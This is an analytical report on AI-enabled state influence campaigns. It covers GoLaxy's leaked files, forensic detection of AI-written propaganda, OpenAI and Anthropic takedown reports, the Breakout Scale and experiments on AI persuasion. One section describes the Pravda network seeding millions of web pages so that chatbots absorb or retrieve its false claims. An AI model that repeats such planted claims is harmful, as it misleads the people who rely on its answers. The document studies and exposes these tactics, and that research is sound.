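One of the leaked documents is a weekly report on online opinion in Taiwan, dated just before the presidential election of January 2024. It tracked 634,448 items and compared how well the candidates' messages were doing. AI can summarise far more posts than a team of analysts could read, and GoLaxy says that DeepSeek's models have improved its monitoring. But counting posts doesn't show whether anybody changed their mind, and the company has a reason to overstate its results because it wants another contract. GoLaxy wrote that GoPro had "already produced certain political effects", but gave no evidence that an outsider could check. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Russian campaigns also exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

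People who have read the same documents disagree about how much of GoPro was in use. In an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that GoLaxy was already running subtle AI-driven operations. The New York Times found it unclear whether the company had used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. According to the documents, GoLaxy spread messages in Hong Kong that played down opposition to the 2020 national security law, and in December 2023 it recommended messages for exploiting divisions in Taiwan. Former American officials saw no evidence that it had run an operation in the United States.

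GoLaxy denies building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. The denial is hard to accept in full because the company began deleting references to its national security work from its website after the newspaper contacted it. But the files are weak evidence that GoLaxy has an army of AI personas. Most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before DeepSeek released R1, and Ohlberg reports that researchers found the known accounts at an early stage of development. It seems safe to conclude that GoLaxy collects data on a very large scale for state clients and has helped with some campaigns. The company may since have solved its earlier problems with better models, but nothing in the files can show that. Max Lesser, an analyst quoted in Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025), says it remains unclear whether AI makes such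 operations more effective.

### How investigators recognise machine-written campaigns

Operators who use AI to write articles sometimes publish their instructions to the model along with the text. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles from 84 fake news sites belonging to the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516. They found traces of instructions to an AI model on 50 of the sites. In one case, the model had added a ten-point checklist confirming that it had rewritten an article in French, condemned President Macron, spoken well of Vladimir Putin and removed all mention of other media.

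Patterns across the whole collection matched the checklist. On average, 11% of the sentences in the propaganda articles contained quotations, compared with 32% in ordinary French news articles. One would expect this if the model was told to leave out other media. Nearly 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the ordinary ones.

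Icard and colleagues also tried to identify the model. Their test relied on the fact that language models asked to rewrite a text tend to change machine-written text less than human writing. Three versions of Meta's Llama 3, which an earlier investigation had named as likely sources, fit this pattern, but a model from Mistral fit it even better. The test can therefore narrow the list of possible models but not identify which one was used.

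A careful operator could delete the checklists, and AI that varies the wording of every post makes repeated text harder to find. Icard and colleagues used a single AI model to search for leaked instructions and did not check its accuracy against human readers, so their counts are approximate. Proving that a machine wrote a text does not show who paid for it. Doublethink Lab connected accounts to GoLaxy through a mistake by the company's engineers, who had followed or befriended two of the accounts under their own names.

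### Seeding web pages to shape chatbot answers

Some propaganda may be aimed at chatbots more than at people. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a group of pro-Russian websites now known as the Pravda network. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently with little interest in human readers. Researchers call the suspected tactic of targeting chatbots "LLM grooming", after the large language models that chatbots run on. The articles could reach a chatbot's answers if developers include them in the text used to train its model, or if the chatbot finds them when it searches the web.

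In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues got a very different result that April. They put 13 questions about Russian disinformation to four chatbots, repeated them from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to support a false claim.

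Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. Obscure questions probably don't explain most of the gap between the two teams' results, because ten of the 13 questions Alyukov and colleagues used were NewsGuard's or similarly narrow. The gap seems more likely to come from differences in how the teams counted answers and which chatbots they tested.

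They attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search brings up whatever else exists. Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. They argue that if grooming worked, Pravda sites should also have appeared in answers to broader questions.

That argument shows that the network has not taken over chatbots' answers on well-known subjects. It does less to rule out deliberate manipulation, because someone seeding the web would succeed first where the fewest other sources covered the topic. An article from Ridl similarly argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. Alyukov and colleagues themselves accept that propagandists may deliberately create some data voids by inventing stories that no reliable outlet has had reason to cover. On present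 evidence, seeding probably works on obscure topics and hardly at all elsewhere, and few people ask chatbots obscure questions that match a Pravda story.

Both tests used chatbots that could search the web, so they are weak evidence of what models absorb in training. Quelle and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* that found that models rate governments more favourably when asked in the language of a country with tight media control. This suggests that a state can shape a model by dominating the text available in a language. That is much harder for a network of fringe websites to do in English than in a language with little text online. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, removed the Pravda sites from their training data. Such a filter works only on sites that investigators have already identified, and it misses stories that other websites have copied from them.

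## AI-enabled influence campaigns documented since 2025

Companies that sell AI provide most of the public evidence about AI-enabled influence campaigns. When OpenAI finds that someone is using ChatGPT to run one, its investigators can read the prompts, ban the accounts and look for the resulting posts on social media. The prompts sometimes contain budgets, staff numbers or a manager's corrections, which someone studying only the posts would not see.

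OpenAI also rates most of these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign's content spreads beyond its own accounts. The table lists campaigns that OpenAI has linked to China, Russia or Iran since 2025, with its ratings.

| Campaign | Likely origin | Main target or audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber special operations" | China | Critics of the Communist Party; Japan's Sanae Takaichi | None given |
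| "Nine—emdash Line" | China | The Philippines, Vietnam and Hong Kong | 2 |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | China | American data centres | 1 |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | China | American tariffs and technology policy | 1 |
| "Fish Food" | Russia | Ukraine and its supporters; plans for Africa | 3 |
| "Stop News" | Russia | Africa and Britain | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Western countries | 3 |
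| "No Bell" | Russia | Sub-Saharan Africa | 4 |
| "Dark Clark" | Russia | Latin America | 5 |
| "Bogus Bylines" | Iran | Readers of news about the US-Iran war | 4 |
| STORM-2035 | Iran | X users, through accounts posing as Latinos | 1 |

### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user whom the company links to Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against the Communist Party's critics at home and abroad. The link is fairly firm because details in the reports match material online. One report used the phrase "pro-Japan exhibition hall" for a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The same words appear in the logo of a site that OpenAI had already connected to Spamouflage, a long-running network that Meta attributes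 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister and had criticised the state of human rights in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. Under the plan, fake foreign residents would email Japanese politicians to complain about her views on immigration. Other accounts would accuse her of far-right sympathies, or stir up anger about American tariffs to draw attention away from China.

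ChatGPT refused to help with the campaign. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, so it seems to have gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI then found the campaign's hashtag, which means roughly "right-wing symbiont", on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. In November, after Takaichi suggested that Japan could give military help if China attacked Taiwan, accounts posting the same memes began to criticise her in English too.

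Hardly anyone saw the campaign's content. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four. OpenAI probably found only part of the campaign, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 campaign accounts within days.

The user reported that the wider programme had 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. They were experimenting with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. OpenAI's lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). The posts got little attention. The user's unit counted more than 50,000 on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments.

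The programme may have done more harm to individual dissidents than to public opinion. The user described operators spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the activist Jie Lijian, which fits a 2023 report by Voice of America. The user also claimed that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. OpenAI could not check these claims, and officials reporting on their own unit have a reason to exaggerate. If the impersonation happened, it would be a serious matter between the two governments even if only the dissident heard the warning.

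*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a smaller campaign about the South China Sea, though OpenAI is less sure who ran it. OpenAI named it "Nine—emdash Line" after China's nine-dash line on maps of the sea and the em dashes in the posts. The operators were in China and behaved somewhat like Spamouflage, but OpenAI found no technical link. They used ChatGPT to write posts in bulk that blamed Vietnam for environmental damage, accused President Marcos of the Philippines of taking drugs and insulted Hong Kong's democracy activists. Often the only replies came from accounts in the same network. The Philippine news site Philstar independently found some of the accounts still posting on X after OpenAI had banned their operators from ChatGPT.

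### Campaigns against American AI

In June 2026 OpenAI described two Chinese campaigns that attacked American technology policy and, in one case, OpenAI itself. OpenAI thinks the people behind one of them, "Data Center Bandwagon", probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, they complained on X that data centres were pushing up household electricity bills. The news stories they linked to were genuine. They used ChatGPT to write their comments and code for logging in to many accounts automatically. They also used it to draw comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auctions, in which power suppliers bid to be available at times of peak demand.

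The operators of "Tech and Tariffs" used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, and one called their accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI could not determine which institution the operators belonged to. They had ChatGPT draw cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy, and told it to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. ChatGPT does not seem to have written those posts. OpenAI inferred the connection because the accounts reposted one another and quoted the same tweet within a few hours. Most posts from both campaigns got little or no response.

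These two campaigns matter mainly because they show influence operations becoming a tool in the AI race. The American lead rests largely on data centres, so if enough American towns refused to have them nearby, the lead would shrink and China would have spent almost nothing. A similar campaign had already targeted another industry. In 2022, fake Spamouflage accounts attacked the Australian company Lynas over a rare-earth plant it planned to build in Texas, and then two other companies that had announced new production in North America. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant both concluded that the aim was to hurt China's competitors.

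OpenAI points out that both the rare-earth campaign and the attacks on OpenAI came after Chinese planners had made the relevant industry a national priority. This is only weak evidence of an order from Beijing, because China's five-year plans give priority to many industries. Operators from other countries also run such campaigns. Model Republic traced the pro-Nvidia accounts to an Israeli operation.

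Americans had many reasons of their own to dislike data centres. According to a Gallup poll cited in SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, more of them would oppose a data centre near their home than a nuclear power plant. The campaign's posts, which almost nobody read, cannot explain that opposition. OpenAI saw no sign that the campaign had shifted public opinion, but SlashGear's headline attributes nearly the opposite finding to the company. Exposing a campaign can therefore cause harm too. People worried about their electricity bills may be accused of spreading Chinese propaganda, and OpenAI, which needs data centres, stands to gain if people believe the accusation.

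### Russian fronts, from fake newsreaders to real employees

Russian operators have had more success than Chinese ones, mostly by relying on other people's audiences or reputations. In the "Fish Food" campaign, for example, operators used ChatGPT to translate and write posts in Russian, English and Spanish that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. OpenAI links the campaign to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but does not attribute it to a particular state agency. Some posts appeared under Rybar's name, and others on accounts with no declared connection to it.

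One prompt produced seven tweets, six of which OpenAI found on six different X accounts. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The sample is very small and the tweets' wording differed, but the gap in views is so large that the number of followers probably explains most of it.

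Someone in the same group also asked ChatGPT to translate and edit proposals for covert work in Africa. In the proposals, Rybar offered clients a team to interfere in an election, a network of local agents and paid articles in the French-language press. The ideas for Madagascar included inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals, so they are evidence only of what Rybar, or someone acting for it, hoped to sell.

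The "Stop News" operation tried to build its own audience with fake news outlets aimed at Africa and Britain. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) traces it to Russia and finds it consistent with the work of a marketing company, partly because the same users wrote advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. The users gave ChatGPT a long Russian text, asked for a video script, then had the script translated into French. For the most elaborate videos, they cut the script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to turn each piece into a prompt for another company's video generator. Many of the videos had an AI-generated newsreader. The operation's most popular TikTok video had 63,300 views, but its main Africa account on X had 172 followers.

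The International Burke Institute claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the people using ChatGPT to promote it were very likely in Russia. They told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian speakers, but an article on the institute's website mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and some other Slavic languages. Germans call the coalition the *Ampel*.

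The institute's main product was a "sovereignty index" that ranked countries in a way that made Russia look good. Its reports on France, Germany and the European Union were close to polemics. The operators copied real research so that these would appear alongside respectable work. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

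AI played a fairly small part. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the site. Most of these posts had few views, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* confirms that the institute listed some of the council's own experts without their agreement. This confirmation independently supports the charge of deception but not the link to Russia. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI could not determine whether they knew about the operators in Russia.

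OpenAI began investigating the influence operation "No Bell" after a tip from Meta. The operation likely came from Russia, and its ChatGPT user sometimes pasted in a manager's instructions, written in Russian. OpenAI found 53 articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an invented scholar who had supposedly graduated from the University of Bergen and whose photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. News websites in several African countries published the operation's articles. One argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that the purpose was to antagonise President Trump's team.

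"Dark Clark" received the highest rating. OpenAI exposed it in October 2026 and named it after Mia Clark, the invented head of a think tank called the Social Research Center. The centre said it studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). It employed local people, who seem to have done honest research without knowing they worked for Russians. The operators discussed wages, hiring and firing in reports they produced with ChatGPT, so OpenAI thinks they controlled the centre. Nobody has tied them to a particular Russian agency, but they asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more often than about any other Russian organisation.

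The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, and its fakes were much more harmful than its research. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the operators spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, they released another recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. The rating of 5 is based largely on such denials and fact-checks, which show that officials took the rumours seriously but not how many people believed them.

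### Campaigns by Iran and against it

On the same day that it exposed "Dark Clark", OpenAI exposed an operation run from Iran, which it called "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators behaved like a business running campaigns for hire, but OpenAI did not name a company or a client. The operators invented at least seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to revise articles in English. One of these journalists, a supposed freelance writer named Ervin B. Hoskins, warned Americans in a small Florida newspaper about the consequences of war with Iran, according to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026). Articles under the same name appeared in Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor.

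The operators stepped up their work after the war between the United States and Iran began in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They placed almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets. That was enough for a rating of 4, but Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Iran's earlier STORM-2035 operation had no such placements. Its tweets about Iran's negotiations with Washington typically got 150 to 350 views and no likes, according to OpenAI (2025).

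Iranians have also been a target. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged them to overthrow their government. The researchers, who work with Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, called the network PRISONBREAK. The accounts were created in 2023 but did nearly all their posting after January 2025, mostly during Middle Eastern working hours.

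The most serious episode came on 23 June 2025, near the end of a twelve-day war, when Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison, which holds many political prisoners. The strikes lasted from 11:17 to 12:18. At 12:05, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video that appeared to show the prison's entrance exploding. Several international news organisations republished it before BBC Persian identified it as fake. At 12:36, 18 minutes after the last strike, the network began telling people in Tehran that the area was safe and urging them to go and free the prisoners.

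Fittarelli and colleagues think that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network, mainly because the timing of its posts suggests that the operators knew about the strikes beforehand. The video appeared 48 minutes after the first bombs, and a well-prepared team might just have been able to make a short clip in that time without any warning. But the network also posted a second, professionally edited video within an hour of the last strike, and it had matched its messages to other Israeli operations during the war.

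The researchers' second suspect is the United States, which could have known about the strike in advance. Trump had also posted in favour of regime change the day before. However, the network's working hours fit Israel better, and it promoted a pro-Israeli account. The researchers think it unlikely that any other government was responsible, but they do not consider the question settled.

The network's posts usually got little genuine engagement. The second prison video had 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, and several clips of people supposedly shouting slogans from their balconies had between 20,000 and 60,000 views, but the operators increased these numbers by posting in large X groups and may have paid for promotion. They failed to draw a crowd to the prison, which Israeli aircraft had just bombed. This was still the most dangerous of the campaigns, despite its modest audience, because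 it would have sent civilians there if it had succeeded.

In 2026, a marketing firm working for the Israeli government created a fake American think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, according to *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026), which draws on reporting by the magazine Responsible Statecraft. The institute published more than 100 reports without named authors in little more than a week, apparently so that search engines and AI assistants would pick them up. Researchers suspect the pro-Russian Pravda network of using a similar tactic. The firm's client is clearer here than in the PRISONBREAK case, but the effect on chatbots' answers is unclear.

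### The limits of company reports

Company reports are good evidence that these campaigns existed. OpenAI usually publishes examples of the posts, and outsiders have confirmed some of its findings. The reports are much weaker evidence of how many campaigns there are, which countries run them and how much they depend on AI.

A company can see how people misuse its own models, but influence operators often use other companies' models too. OpenAI doesn't know which tools produced the newsreader in "Stop News" or the cartoons of Takaichi. In 2025 Anthropic exposed a business that sold influence campaigns to clients in several countries. The business used Claude to run about 100 fake personas on X and Facebook and to decide when each should like, share or comment on other people's posts. Anthropic thought the work resembled state campaigns but could not confirm who the clients were. The personas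 interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. OpenAI later linked the operation to people it had banned in 2024, a connection neither company could have found from its own data alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic cannot monitor an open-weight model running on an operator's own computer. OpenAI learned about the Chinese teams' experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen only because one official used ChatGPT to edit the paperwork. More careful operators would not leave such a trace, so the known campaigns probably overrepresent careless ones and may make influence operations look less competent than they are.

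Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its cases are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. OpenAI does not allow people in China or Russia to use ChatGPT, so operators there break its rules just by using it. OpenAI attributes none of the campaigns in the table to the United States or one of its allies. Academics found the network that was most likely Israeli, and a magazine reported on the Hanover Institute. OpenAI's list is therefore not good evidence that only America's rivals run such campaigns.

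Commercial and political interests may add to the imbalance. OpenAI presents its investigations as part of a mission to build "democratic AI", and its warning about data centres supports its own building plans. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) notes that Anthropic's September report covers influence operations and also accuses Chinese AI companies of trying to copy Claude. Anthropic's chief executive wants tighter chip controls on China. Both companies have also had Pentagon contracts, which might make them reluctant to expose an American campaign, though there is no evidence that either has hidden one. But a company that sells a chatbot would also like people to believe that it is of little use to propagandists, so OpenAI's low ratings need checking too.

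In 2024 OpenAI gave "Stop News" a rating of 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws to add material to the sites without their owners' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to 2.

Outside checks will matter more if operators start running models on their own machines. The number of campaigns that AI companies expose could then fall even while the real number rises, and investigators would have to work mainly from the posts. Fittarelli and colleagues already work this way, and they could not conclusively identify the operators of PRISONBREAK, partly because researchers lack access to important data about the accounts.

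## How much AI-enabled influence campaigns change opinion

An influence campaign can publish thousands of posts that nobody reads, or reach a large audience without changing anyone's mind. To judge how much AI matters, we need to separate output (how much content the operators produce), reach (how many real people see it), persuasion (how far those people change their views) and consequence (what happens in politics as a result). AI has clearly raised output, but its effect on the other three is much less certain.

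Russia's campaign around the American election of 2016, before generative AI, shows that a campaign can produce a lot of content and reach many people without any detected effect on their opinions. About 400 people at the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the campaign's height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. As many as 126 million Americans could have seen some of it on Facebook. But on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, according to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025). The chair of the Democratic National Committee resigned after Russian military intelligence stole and leaked the committee's emails, but nobody has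 traced a comparable result to the fake posts.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI uses the scale that Ben Nimmo, who now leads its investigations, proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020). He argued that investigators cannot measure changes in opinion while a campaign is running, because they rarely know what the operators wanted and cannot separate the campaign's influence from everything else that people read and hear. But they can track whether content reaches a community, which it must do before it can change anyone's views there.

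Analysts can rate an influence campaign by how far its content has spread. They first identify the insertion point, which is the community where the operators first planted the content. Then they look for breakout moments, when someone outside the operation carries the content to a new audience.

| Rating | How far the content has spread | Earlier example from Nimmo | Campaigns OpenAI has rated since 2025 |
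|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform | 15,000 Polish tweets in 2017 that fizzled out within hours | "Tech and Tariffs", "Data Center Bandwagon", STORM-2035 |
| 2 | It spreads on one platform, or appears on several without spreading | The Chinese network Spamouflage in 2019 | "Nine—emdash Line", "Stop News" |
| 3 | It spreads to new communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it | "Fish Food", International Burke Institute |
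| 4 | Mainstream media report it | An Iranian fake story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported | "No Bell", "Bogus Bylines" |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | An actor's post linking 5G phone networks to Covid-19 | "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The leak of the Democrats' emails | None |

Seven of these ten campaigns scored 3 or lower. The 1 for "Data Center Bandwagon" is the least certain rating, because OpenAI gave a number for "Tech and Tariffs" but said only that it had found no meaningful breakout for "Data Center Bandwagon".

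The highest ratings have risen since OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), which covered five operations and rated none above 2, but AI is probably not the main reason. The campaigns rated 4 got into the news by offering editors articles under the names of invented experts. Propagandists used this tactic long before ChatGPT made the articles easier to write.

A high rating doesn't show that a campaign achieved much. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged protesters to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still puts the operation in category 6, because an investigator who had spotted it beforehand would have had to treat it as urgent. By the same rule, the PRISONBREAK network, which told people in Tehran to free prisoners, might also be in category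 6, although it drew no crowd. A campaign with a low rating can still affect its target, since a fake obituary that frightens one dissident could be in category 1.

### Experiments on persuasion

The scale doesn't measure how the content affects people who see it. Researchers have mostly studied that with survey experiments. An early one was *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024). Its lead author, Josh Goldstein, is not the Brett Goldstein who received the GoLaxy papers. The team took six articles from covert campaigns that Iran or Russia had probably run, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. In December 2021 they showed some of these articles to 8,221 American adults.

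Each propaganda article made a main claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. When a fluent English speaker improved the prompts and chose the best of three outputs, agreement rose to 52.7%, so GPT-3 with human help could persuade more readers than the original propaganda. These effects are large, but most readers probably had no settled opinion about Saudi funding for the wall, and the researchers questioned them immediately after reading.

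In the largest study so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults each chatted about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models set up to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. They could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

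A typical setup shifted opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Conversations with a model shifted opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training, they estimated a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. This counts against the theory behind GoLaxy's profiles, which is that knowing someone in detail makes them much easier to sway.

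Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. The same instruction made the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

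When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive, which suggests that lying does not help. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims. They do not appear to make the models less persuasive either, so they matter little to a propagandist. Small models can also be persuasive. Extra training raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

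### AI against expert persuaders

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics. The table gives the average shift on the same 0-to-100 scale, compared with a non-political chat.

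| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

None of the human persuaders reliably beat the AI. The AI's main advantage was speed. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to write at the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

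Another of the experiments measured behaviour. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

However, most of the effect wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after their political conversations. Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A new donation decision showed no lasting effect from either. An effect of 1.9 points is still impressive for one conversation, but the decline suggests that an operator who wants to change an election would have to reach people shortly before they vote, or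 keep talking to them. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

Experiments with paid participants cannot show what a real propagandist gains from AI. The best evidence comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that was part of a Russian-linked campaign. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023, before the BBC exposed it that December.

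Until September 2023 the site mostly copied articles word for word, largely from the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. Around 20 September its operators began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with a slant that suited the campaign. Wack and colleagues could date the change because the site sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including a note that an article favoured Republicans and Trump. The operators also used AI to score incoming stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to run.

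After the switch, the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had published unusually little in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the gain. The site also covered a wider range of topics, though the war in Gaza, which began less than three weeks after the switch, accounts for part of that shift. Some other change at the site could have contributed to both results.

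Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about Ukraine from before or after the site's operators switched to AI. Both sets increased readers' agreement with the articles' claims. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore gave the operators more articles without an obvious loss of quality, but it did not make each article more persuasive.

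This was still a survey, and its participants were not DC Weekly's readers. It also tested the less important part of the operation. Most of the site's articles were meant to make it look like a real newspaper, so that readers would trust a few carefully invented stories. One was that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Members of the US Congress and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it. AI seems to have helped this story mainly by producing the other articles that made the site look real.

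### Why laboratory and field results differ

Laboratory experiments probably overstate what a campaign achieves. Participants are paid to take part, so they read articles that they might otherwise scroll past. They also see only one side, whereas a voter during an election may encounter propaganda, a rebuttal, several advertisements and a relative's opinion in the same evening. Researchers also usually measure the effect within minutes, before it fades.

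An influence campaign's effect on opinion depends mostly on how many people see it. One of the more popular tweets from Iran's STORM-2035 operation got 350 views. If it persuaded people as well as GPT-3's articles did in an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, where they raised agreement by 19 percentage points, it would win over about 67 people, and for most of them the effect would soon fade. Doubling its persuasiveness would add another 67, while getting a celebrity to share it could add thousands. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise point out that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness. They add that the median political conversation in their experiments lasted 14 minutes, which is hard to arrange outside a paid survey.

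Field studies can understate the effect of influence campaigns, because they miss the campaigns that nobody caught and struggle to detect small effects. A study that finds no detectable effect therefore doesn't show that there was none. For example, a study that can only detect shifts of two percentage points would miss a campaign that moved the vote by half a point, which can be enough to decide a close election.

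Some harms may also build up too slowly for either method to detect. A campaign might leave people's views on tariffs unchanged but make them slightly less willing to believe anything they read. After five years, it would be very hard to tell how much of that distrust came from foreign propaganda rather than domestic politics. This possibility deserves some weight, but also caution, because no evidence can rule out an effect that is too slow to measure.

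Few researchers could justify running a real influence campaign on the public, so some build simulations. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial social network with up to 100,000 agents. Some play ordinary users, others run a campaign, and a hidden manager guides the campaigners. When an ordinary user sees a post, a language model assesses it, and a fixed rule then determines whether and how much the user's beliefs change. The researchers also run the simulation without the campaigners and measure the campaign's effect as the difference between the two runs.

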